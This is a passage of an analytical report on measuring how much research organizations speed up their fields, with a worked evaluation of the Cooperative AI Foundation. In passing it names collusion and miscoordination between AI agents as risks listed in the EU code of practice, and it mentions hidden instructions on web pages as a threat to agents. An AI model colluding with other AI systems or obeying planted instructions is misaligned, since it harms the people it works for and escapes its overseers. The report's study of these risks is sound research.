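Here Y(t) is the number of papers on the organization's topic, Y(j, t) is the number on comparison topic j, and w(j) is that topic's weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The original method handles only one treated case, so *Measuring the Invisible* (2026), an evaluation of public funding for open source software, had to look for extensions. A dedicated organization usually has just one topic, so this limit usually doesn't matter.

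Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, used synthetic control to study a surge of mathematics papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before journals publish it. From January to August 2026, the mathematics section listed 47,127 papers, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. They built a synthetic mathematics section from 18 other subjects, using data from 2018 to 2025, and it predicted 42,113 papers. The actual count was 11.9% higher. Growth that mathematics shared with other subjects accounts for roughly 6,800 of the 11,800 additional papers, leaving about 5,000 unexplained.

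Synthetic control looks good in this case partly because the simpler method, extending the section's own earlier trend, gave such unstable estimates. When Nee and colleagues extended that trend to 2026, the excess was 36.8% with a 2018 starting year and 62.1% with a 2020 one. With synthetic control, reasonable changes to the starting year and the comparison subjects gave estimates between 9.6% and 14.9%.

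They then ran two kinds of placebo test. First, they treated each of the other subjects as if it had had the surge, and measured how far it departed from its own synthetic version. Among the 15 subjects with a good enough fit, mathematics had the largest departure relative to its earlier errors. If all 15 were equally likely to come first, the chance of this would be 1 in 15, or 0.067, which is the lowest that a test with 15 subjects can give. To reach the usual 5% level, an evaluator needs at least 19 comparison topics, and with only 19, the organization's topic must have the largest departure of all.

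Second, they pretended the surge had begun in an earlier year. The gaps were 1.1% for 2023, 1.9% for 2024 and −6.6% for 2025. The 2025 gap is a warning, because it is more than half the size of the real result and they had no event to explain it.

Placebo tests can also change the conclusion about the invented organization. Suppose its five matched topics ended with 15, 25, 35, 50 and 75 papers a year. Their average is still 40, but one of them outgrew the organization's topic without having such an organization. With 60 papers a year, the organization's topic ranks second of six, which is not unusual.

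Nee and colleagues say their design measures how unusual mathematics was, not how much of the surge AI caused. AI also helps people write papers in physics and computer science, and synthetic control subtracts any effect AI had equally on every subject. Similarly, if an organization's ideas helped every comparison topic as much as its own, the method would find no effect.

### When the timing was an accident

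Matching can't rule out that founders, like prize committees, choose topics that were already likely to grow. Some economists have avoided this problem by studying events whose timing was unrelated to a topic's prospects.

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied the American Type Culture Collection, which stores cell lines and other biological materials and supplies them to researchers. Important materials are more likely to end up in such a collection, so the papers that describe them would get many citations anyway. But three groups of materials moved there for reasons unrelated to their importance, two because research institutes ran short of money and one because the scientist who maintained it changed jobs. Furman and Stern followed 108 papers linked to these materials and 108 similar papers, mostly from the same journals and years.

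In one of their main estimates, the linked papers received 112% more citations than the others for reasons unrelated to the move, and the move raised the linked papers' citations by about another 70%. Someone who looked only at the years after the move would have seen that the linked papers had about 3.6 times as many citations as the others (2.12 × 1.7), and might have credited the collection with the whole difference. Across versions of the analysis, the estimated effect of the move ranged from 57% to 135%.

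Furman and Stern found no clear upward trend in the nine years before the move. They also checked whether citations had shifted to the linked papers from closely related papers by the same authors. The related papers gained citations too, so such a shift probably doesn't explain the result.

An evaluator could borrow part of this design by tracking citations to papers written on the organization's problem before its founding, and comparing them with citations to similar papers from the same venues. This would provide dozens of papers instead of one topic. But they would be much less informative than dozens of separate cases, because anything else that affected the topic around the founding date would affect all of them.

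A similar comparison can show how losing a leader changes a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths until the deaths. Afterwards, the dead scientists' collaborators published less in the affected subfields, while people who had never worked with them published more (8.6% more on average, in the working paper). Much of the new work came from outside the subfield, and it was disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

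Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. If so, a dominant organization might attract its own fellows and grantees to a problem while discouraging others from approaching it differently. This effect is less likely for a neglected problem, which few outsiders want to work on, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that organize research differently from the life sciences. Even so, the possibility is another reason to count growth outside the founding community separately. If an organization closed suddenly because its donor went bankrupt, the years afterwards would test its influence better than the years after its founding.

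### Choosing comparison topics in AI safety

Most organizations open when someone decides the time is right, so an evaluator needs comparison topics that seemed just as promising to well-informed people. Funders' records would be a good place to look for them. For example, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind lists initiatives for which it wants founders. If only some initiatives find founders, the rest could serve as a comparison group, since the same funder thought them all worth starting at the same time. Founders will probably pick the best ideas on the list, but this would bias the comparison less than using topics that no funder had ever considered.

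Comparison topics should be close enough to share the same trends but not so close that the organization affects them, because this spillover can make the estimate too high or too low. In the invented case, suppose the organization drew two papers a year away from each of the five matched topics. Without it, they would have averaged 42 papers instead of 40, so its effect on its own topic was 18 papers a year, not 20. If its ideas instead added ten papers a year to each matched topic, they would have averaged 30 without it. Its effect on its own topic would then be 30 papers a year, and it would also be responsible for 50 papers a year elsewhere.

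Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this by discarding any comparison paper that was closely related to the dead scientist's work. They could do this because they had tens of thousands of subfields. AI safety has perhaps twenty, many of which share funders, and the same people move between them. An evaluator may have to use topics from elsewhere in machine learning, which the organization is less likely to have influenced but which are also less similar to its own topic.

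Small numbers add uncertainty even when the comparison topics are well chosen. If the counts vary only by chance, the 95% range for the estimated effect of 20 papers is about 2 to 38. Real counts vary more, because one productive research group can start or stop working on a topic. Multi-agent safety had 45 papers in eight years at the three leading machine learning conferences, too few for a useful year-to-year comparison. Combining several years reduces the noise but makes the evaluation take longer.

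Changing labels can also make a field appear to grow when it hasn't. Molecular nanotechnology, for instance, began as a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Muehlhauser reports that this idea has attracted little funding or scientific attention since the 1980s, and that most of what people now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science. Counting every paper labeled "nanotechnology" would make the original field look very successful. Researchers should therefore use the same rule for which papers to count in every year and topic, including papers from before the label existed.

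### Topics that ChatGPT affected differently

Difference-in-differences can account for a shock that affects all the topics equally, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 affected some much more than others. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts papers at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The number on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, while neural machine translation, which had peaked at 64 papers in 2019, stayed flat. If someone had founded an organization to promote language model research in 2022 and used machine translation as the comparison, its estimated effect would have been more than 400 papers a year.

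Safety topics differ in the same way. Researchers can study deception in chatbots much more easily now that they have capable chatbots to test, but work on the theoretical questions of agent foundations hardly depends on having such chatbots. Even if two topics had grown at the same rate for the ten years before 2022, that wouldn't reveal this difference, because it had not yet affected their growth.

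One remedy is to match topics on how much they stood to gain from language models. Suppose the invented organization's own topic relies on language models, as do the three matched topics that ended with 35, 50 and 75 papers, while the two that ended with 15 and 25 don't. The fairer comparison is then with the first three, which averaged about 53 papers. This reduces the estimated effect from 20 papers to about 7.

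The evaluator should judge a field's reliance on language models from papers written before the organization opened. The organization may have persuaded people to study its problem with language models, so matching fields on later papers could subtract part of its effect. Ending the comparison in 2022 avoids the shock, but it doesn't help evaluate an organization founded in 2021, and it leaves out the years in which AI safety grew most.

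The mathematics surge shows that shocks can also come later. Nee and colleagues found almost no gap between real and synthetic mathematics until 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. They think AI tools had by then become reliable enough for routine use in research. The number of mathematics papers rose by 34% in a year, but the number of authors rose by only 17%. A theoretical safety topic could have grown in 2026 just because proofs had become easier to produce, so its evaluator should count authors as well as papers and compare it with equally mathematical topics.

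### Did the AI safety community speed up interpretability?

In 2026, members of the effective altruism community argued online about what AI safety work had achieved. One sceptic doubted that it had done much for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The sceptic argued that companies would have paid for this research anyway because their customers don't want a black box. Some replies defended the research as useful, but a useful field could still have grown without AI safety work.

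Another reply ranked AI companies by the citations of their recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, which was far ahead of the rest. This counts somewhat against the sceptic, because companies with similar products should do similar amounts of this research if customer demand explained everything. But the ranking came from a quick search, companies differ in size and in how much they publish, and researchers who care about safety may have gathered at a few of them. The ranking also shows only where the work happens, and the total might have been much the same without the safety community.

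To make a strong case, the sceptic would need to compare interpretability with other subjects that AI companies have commercial reasons to study but that safety organizations did little to promote, such as making models cheaper to run. If interpretability grew no faster than these, the safety community probably added little to its growth. The case would be stronger if companies with few ties to that community started interpretability teams at about the same time as the others.

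Defenders of the community would need to show that interpretability outgrew those subjects, and preferably that it began to before companies had much commercial reason to care. They would also need evidence about the people involved. The case would be much stronger if the researchers who started the leading teams had been planning to work on something else and came to interpretability through concern about AI risk.

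Both sides would first have to agree on what counts as interpretability. Ochiai and Matsuo's estimate covers a broad subject that includes LIME, a tool for explaining any classifier's individual predictions. A bank or a hospital might want such explanations whether or not anyone worried about advanced AI, so the sceptic is probably right about much of this work. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, is different. In 2015, years before anyone sold a modern chatbot, Chris Olah, who coined the term and did much to found the subject, was at an effective altruism conference where AI risk dominated the conversation.

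Concern about safety therefore probably made mechanistic interpretability start sooner, though nobody has shown by how much. Difference-in-differences can't measure this, because a new field has no earlier growth to match against that of other fields. An estimate would have to come from the founders' own accounts and from what other researchers were planning at the time.

### What histories add

Muehlhauser's case studies have no control groups, but some contain useful comparisons. In bioethics, the contrast between Europe and the United States supports Baker's explanation that American doctors had left a vacuum, but it is little help in judging the effect of the philanthropists who paid for the first centres. To isolate that effect, we would need a country with the same vacuum but no such centres. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early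 funders. He thinks their $10–20 million probably played a major role, but adds that it is hard to know.

Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, can be compared with other conservative legal projects in the United States, such as public interest law firms. By the 1980s it was entering the mainstream of American law schools, while the other projects were doing much worse. A favourable political climate can't explain the difference, since they all shared it. One possible explanation is the work of Henry Manne, who organized fellowships, conferences and training seminars. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended his seminars. Another is that the idea was unusually fruitful. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that great work was easy then because nobody had yet applied basic economics to subjects such as bankruptcy. An equally active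 organization might have achieved far less with a less fruitful idea.

Histories can also show that an organization's effect depended on an event outside its control. Neoliberal economists had been meeting and developing their ideas since 1938, but they gained most of their political influence after the economic crisis of the 1970s. Someone evaluating their policy influence in the 1950s would have found little. An evaluator in the 1980s might have attributed all of it to the crisis, although the crisis helped them partly because they had an alternative ready. The same could be true of a safety organization that prepared research questions before 2022 and saw its topic grow quickly after ChatGPT was released. If the topic grew more than others because of that preparation, subtracting the larger growth as a background trend would hide the organization's main achievement.

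Cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope of reviving them later, suggests that advocates might slow their own field's growth. Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who responded by keeping them out. According to one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to block new members with ties to cryonics. Muehlhauser suspects that these conflicts slowed both fields, but he is very uncertain, because doubts about whether the ideas could work might fully explain the slow growth. Comparing them with equally speculative fields whose advocates were more tactful would help to separate the two explanations.

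An evaluator can use the same kind of historical research to find out why the comparison topics never got an organization. If a founder was ready to start one but the donor died, the topic is an excellent comparison. If nobody tried because the problem looked hopeless, the topic's slow growth is very weak evidence of what the AI safety organization achieved.

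## The Cooperative AI Foundation as a worked case

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, fits the definition of a dedicated organization almost exactly. It supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and on how to prevent harm when they interact. Such harm can occur even when each system is safe on its own. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, although none of them had malfunctioned.

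The research agenda for cooperative AI predates the foundation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, set out the field's research questions in 2020, and NeurIPS hosted the first workshop on the subject that year. According to the Longterm Wiki, the paper led to the creation of the foundation. According to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page, the foundation opened in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss funder that is now Macroscopic Ventures. Dafoe is a trustee of the foundation.

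In a job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the foundation says it is dedicated to supporting the growth and impact of cooperative AI. Its strategy for 2024 stressed the need to overcome the limited attention that universities, AI companies and governments gave the subject (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024), so an evaluation should look for change in all three.

The field's boundary is hard to draw. In the forum post *Cooperative AI*, a member of the foundation's staff quotes several definitions, finds none of them clear, and attributes this to the field being new. According to the job advertisement, the foundation's own understanding of cooperative AI may need to change. Its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, was due to start in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*), and a new strategy could easily bring a new definition. It would be wise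 to fix a rule for what counts before that happens. One possible rule is to count research on AI systems that interact with people or other systems whose goals partly conflict with their own, which game theorists call mixed-motive situations. This would exclude some work the foundation funds, such as tools to help human negotiators in humanitarian crises.

### What the foundation reports

Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, summarizes the foundation's work up to the end of 2024. That year it awarded new grants worth £657,000 and chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applications. Of the attendees at its summer school, 74% said it had made them more motivated to pursue careers in cooperative AI, and a contest at NeurIPS drew 197 participants and 878 submissions. Tilli says that the foundation's work typically takes years to have a measurable impact, so the report focuses on activities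 and the reasons for expecting them to help. Nearly all of these figures are indeed outputs, and none measures what happened to the field.

As of 9 September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no second report on the foundation's overall impact, but the Cape Town fellowship it helps fund had published its own impact report.

Some of the published numbers require care even as measures of output. The foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) gives 177 applications for the first cohort, not 150. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 for the second cohort and a 35% increase, which is consistent with 177 but not with 150, from which the increase would be 60%. The rise may reflect rapidly growing interest, as the foundation believes, but a fellowship is also better known in its second year than in its first.

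Attendance at the summer school, by contrast, fell from over 65 people in 2025 (*Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025)) to 45 in 2026 (*‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026)). The organizers decide how many people to admit, so the drop is not evidence of falling interest. The number of applicants would be a better measure of interest.

### Outside citations

The obvious choices for the core papers are the 2020 agenda, a shorter 2021 *Nature* article by Dafoe and colleagues, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the foundation published in February 2025. The 2020 agenda should have its own column, because people could have cited it even if the foundation had never existed.

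Deciding who is an outsider will be harder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees and advisers include researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, and its grantees work at places including Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. Many of them were prominent in multi-agent research before 2021. Counting them all as insiders could leave so few outsiders that a low outside share would mainly reflect how well the foundation had recruited advisers. Dating each person's tie to the foundation, as suggested earlier, would largely avoid this problem.

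Nobody seems to have published an outside share for these papers. One example shows why someone would have to read the citing papers to work it out. Nugteren, who works at Microsoft, builds on a classification of multi-agent failures from the foundation's 2025 report, which is much more than a perfunctory citation. But the foundation's policy manager gave feedback on Nugteren's paper, so even this outsider had some connection to the foundation.

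### Fellows and their ties

Judging by their biographies, half of the 16 fellows chosen for 2025 came from the founding community. One was the foundation's own research engineer, three had worked at a laboratory it helped set up, and four had supervisors it had funded. By the same count, only three of the 14 fellows for 2026 had such a tie. The fellowship may be reaching further out, but with such small cohorts the drop could be chance, and some fellows may not have mentioned a tie.

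It is too early to calculate a placement rate, since most of the fellows are still students. The rate would also reflect selection more than the fellowship's effect, because the foundation looks for applicants who already show a clear commitment to multi-agent problems. Most fellows would probably have worked on something similar without the fellowship.

Adding the foundation's programmes together would count some people more than once. At the 2026 summer school, three of the four members of the team that won best project were already PhD fellows. The foundation also pays for places at MATS and another fellowship, PIBBSS (*A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, 2025), so MATS could report the same people as its own successes. Claude Formanek, a 2025 fellow, later managed research for the Cape Town fellowship, which is a job in the field but one that the foundation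 helps to pay for.

The rejected applicants are a better source of evidence. Over two years, 417 applications led to 30 fellowships. Comparing the fellows with the 30 strongest applicants the foundation rejected would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as 65% of fellows still working on the problem compared with 30% of the rejected applicants. The Cape Town fellowship accepted about 1 in 100 applicants for its ten places (Cooperative AI Foundation), which suggests roughly a thousand applicants. Pooling the two programs would help a little, but the number of fellows would still limit what the comparison could detect.

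### Multi-agent risks in the European code

During the consultation on the EU's code of practice, the foundation argued for including multi-agent risks, and the final text includes them. Nugteren reports that the code lists collusion and miscoordination among the model tendencies companies should evaluate, and techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents among its safety measures.

This is closer to a mention than to a threshold on the scale used earlier for developers' policies. Multi-agent risk is not one of the four risks that signatories must always consider. Nugteren also points out that testing one model's tendencies can't detect behaviour that arises only when several models interact. The foundation itself seems unsatisfied, as its *New Memo* (2026), published 14 months after the code, says current governance frameworks are not equipped for these risks.

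It is much less clear whether the foundation put the words there. The Maltese regulator IDPC says in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. Any of them could have raised collusion between AI systems, which is not an obscure idea.

Comparing drafts of the code could help show whether the foundation influenced it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out in March, a month after the foundation's report on multi-agent risks, which divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. If those words first appeared in the third draft, the report is a plausible source. If they were already in the first draft, the report can't be the source, and someone would need to find out whether the drafters had heard from the foundation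 before they started. Interviews with the drafters would still be necessary, since two groups can easily use the same words for the same problem.

Companies' own policies provide even less evidence of influence, since METR's December 2025 list of the threats they cover left out interacting agents.

### FOCAL as a test of independence

The foundation's first major grant was $500,000 to help Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon. Another $3 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. The table applies the four tests of independence to FOCAL.

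| Test | Public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $3 million from the foundation's own funder, $500,000 from the foundation | Middle |
| Staff | Conitzer was already a full professor elsewhere | High |
| Governance | FOCAL belongs to a university; Conitzer advises the foundation, not the reverse | Probably high |
| Choice of questions | FOCAL's leaders published their own research agenda | High |

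*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2024) sets out the agenda, which proposes a game theory for highly advanced AI agents. The agenda is close to what the foundation wanted, but Conitzer was established enough to choose his own subject. His papers from before 2021 would show how far his work had moved. The funding is the weak point, because the gifts came from the Center and the foundation, and the Center also provided the foundation's endowment. FOCAL's launch is therefore evidence of one funder's interest rather than two.

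The foundation supplied only a seventh of the $3.5 million. FOCAL would probably have opened without that seventh, perhaps with fewer people, unless the foundation had persuaded the Center to give the rest. The gift also indicates that the foundation's funder could support cooperative AI directly, so if the foundation had never existed, some of the $15 million might have gone to the same researchers. In that case, the foundation's contribution was its staff's work, such as choosing better projects and running the summer schools, rather than the money itself. Macroscopic Ventures is best placed to say what it would have done instead, though one of its grantmakers, Jesse Clifton, is a trustee of the foundation and so has an interest in the answer.

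The foundation's grant to FOCAL ran until 2025. If Conitzer has since replaced it with other funding, FOCAL will have passed the hardest test. The work may already be spreading. Caspar Oesterheld, FOCAL's former assistant director, spoke at the 2026 summer school as a member of Redwood Research, still on how AI agents can coordinate on good outcomes. But he was hardly a newcomer the foundation had discovered. The Center on Long-Term Risk, another foundation grantee, also lists him among its people.

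A smaller grant may be easier to interpret. When Jakob Foerster was starting a laboratory on multi-agent learning at Oxford, the foundation paid £166,370 for its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. The foundation says that this helped the laboratory grow faster, which is believable because Foerster's post didn't depend on the grant. The funding ended in 2023, but Schroeder de Witt had PhD students of his own by 2025, and Foerster was supervising two of the foundation's 2026 fellows. Their work has therefore outlasted the first grant, although the foundation still supports some of their students through its fellowships.

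Later grants went to institutions with other interests. In 2025 the foundation paid the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 Swedish kronor to study how interactions between AI agents could affect international security (Cooperative AI Foundation (2025)). The study may lead to a larger project. If the institute funds that project from its usual sources, the foundation will have brought into the field an organization that could easily have ignored the subject.

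### A start date and comparison topics

Growth is better measured from 2020, when the agenda paper appeared, than from 2021, when the foundation opened. Starting in 2021 would credit the foundation with any later research that the paper would have inspired by itself. Annual counts can't separate the effects of two events only a year apart, so the result is better described as the joint effect of the paper and the foundation.

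Most of the foundation's grant money came later. Its list of grants up to December 2024 has 12 projects worth roughly $3 million. Two began in 2021, none in 2022, and ten in 2023 or 2024. Those ten account for about three-quarters of the money. Because research takes a year or two to appear, most of the grants' effect should show up from 2024 onwards. Researchers were also turning to agents built on language models at that time, which makes the effect of the grants harder to isolate.

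Researchers had been training several agents together for years before 2020, and any growth already under way by then is part of the background trend. Measuring that trend would require counting mixed-motive papers from perhaps 2012 to 2020, including those at the AAMAS conference. The two counts of safety papers described earlier start too late and leave out AAMAS. They are also too small. One includes 45 papers on multi-agent safety, and the foundation's own grantees could account for more than half of those if each of its 12 projects produced two.

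Three comparison topics seem reasonable, each with a different weakness:

- Zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is another's loss. Researchers publish this work at the same conferences and use similar methods, and it has a long history. But it depends less on language models, and some of its researchers may have moved to mixed-motive games because of the foundation.
- Teams of agents that share a goal or an owner. This topic also has a long history, and language models have changed it greatly. Its usual name, cooperative multi-agent learning, would confuse any keyword search for cooperative AI.
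- Security of single agents, such as protection against hidden instructions on a web page. It should capture the growth of safety research on agents, but there was too little of it before 2020 to compare the earlier trends.

The choice of comparison field could decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mixed-motive papers rose from 20 a year in 2020 to 150 in 2026. If papers on zero-sum games tripled over the same period, the expected number of mixed-motive papers in 2026 would be 60, and the estimated effect would be 90 papers a year. If papers on teams with a shared goal grew sixfold, using them as the comparison would raise the expected number to 120 and reduce the effect to 30. Research on teams is the better comparison after 2022 because it gained from the same technology. Research on zero-sum games is more useful for checking whether mixed-motive research grew faster in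 2021 and 2022.

Papers shouldn't be the only outcome measured. It would also help to count outside authors publishing on the subject for the first time, and research groups working on it without funding from the foundation or Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation can't directly buy either of these, the way it can buy papers by funding grantees.

### The foundation or the rise of AI agents

The main rival explanation is that people now study interactions between AI agents because there are suddenly so many agents. The foundation accepts part of this, since its job advertisement says that advanced agents are entering society much sooner than it had expected. The two explanations make different predictions:

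| | If the foundation drove the growth | If language-model agents drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Faster growth than in similar topics by 2021–2022 | Little unusual growth before 2023 |
| Subjects | Includes theory and experiments without language models | Mostly language-model agents, including teams with one owner |
| Newcomers | Many read the agenda or met the foundation before choosing the subject | Most started with agents and found the agenda later, if at all |
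| Problems | Includes those that companies have little reason to solve | Mostly those that get in the way of selling agents |

Both explanations predict more papers, more applicants and more money after 2023, so the rise in fellowship applications isn't evidence for one over the other. The same is true of the largest recent sign of interest, a funding call of up to $10 million that the foundation launched in June 2026 with Google DeepMind, Google's charity Google.org, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA.

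This call is worth roughly twelve times what the foundation awarded in new grants in 2024, so it could be a turning point for the field. But Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives the prospect of millions of agents from different organizations interacting as the reason for the call, and refers to the company's own research. Technion's notice about the call, *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), says that three recent papers inspired it and lists one by Google DeepMind first. The foundation's version, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), cites Dafoe's 2021 article and the foundation's own 2025 report.

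Google DeepMind is also a poor example of an outsider that the foundation won over. Dafoe and another trustee, Thore Graepel, work there, as do several of the advisers. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA would be better examples, but both already had programmes on AI agents or trust between agents. Records showing who proposed the call and how much each partner is paying would be more informative than the total.

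The two explanations may both be partly right. Companies built the agents, but the foundation had a list of research questions ready when the agents arrived, much as the neoliberal economists had a programme ready for the crisis of the 1970s. It may therefore have influenced what newcomers studied more than how many came. Someone could test this by sampling outside papers on interacting agents from 2024 onwards and checking how many use the foundation's concepts, and whether those papers study different problems from the rest. The foundation says in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) that market forces will address some of the problems and leave gaps elsewhere. Growth in research on those gaps would be the best evidence in the foundation's favour.

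### What can be concluded so far

The foundation has paid for much research, probably helped one Oxford laboratory grow sooner, and provided a minority of the money that launched another at Carnegie Mellon. The European code includes a concern that the foundation raised, but the public evidence doesn't show that the foundation caused its inclusion. Interest in multi-agent safety has grown since 2021, and nobody can tell from public data how much of that growth would have happened anyway. The foundation probably had some effect, but its grantees were mostly established academics who would have done research without its money, in some cases on much the same topics.

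The foundation could reduce the uncertainty with little extra work. When it considers a project, it already asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" It could publish the answers it recorded at the time, then check what happened to the projects it narrowly turned down. The joint call, whose awards were due to be announced in autumn 2026, allows a larger test because its rejected proposals will identify researchers who planned to do this work but got no money from the call. If most of them do it within two years anyway, the field no longer depends much on the foundation's grants.
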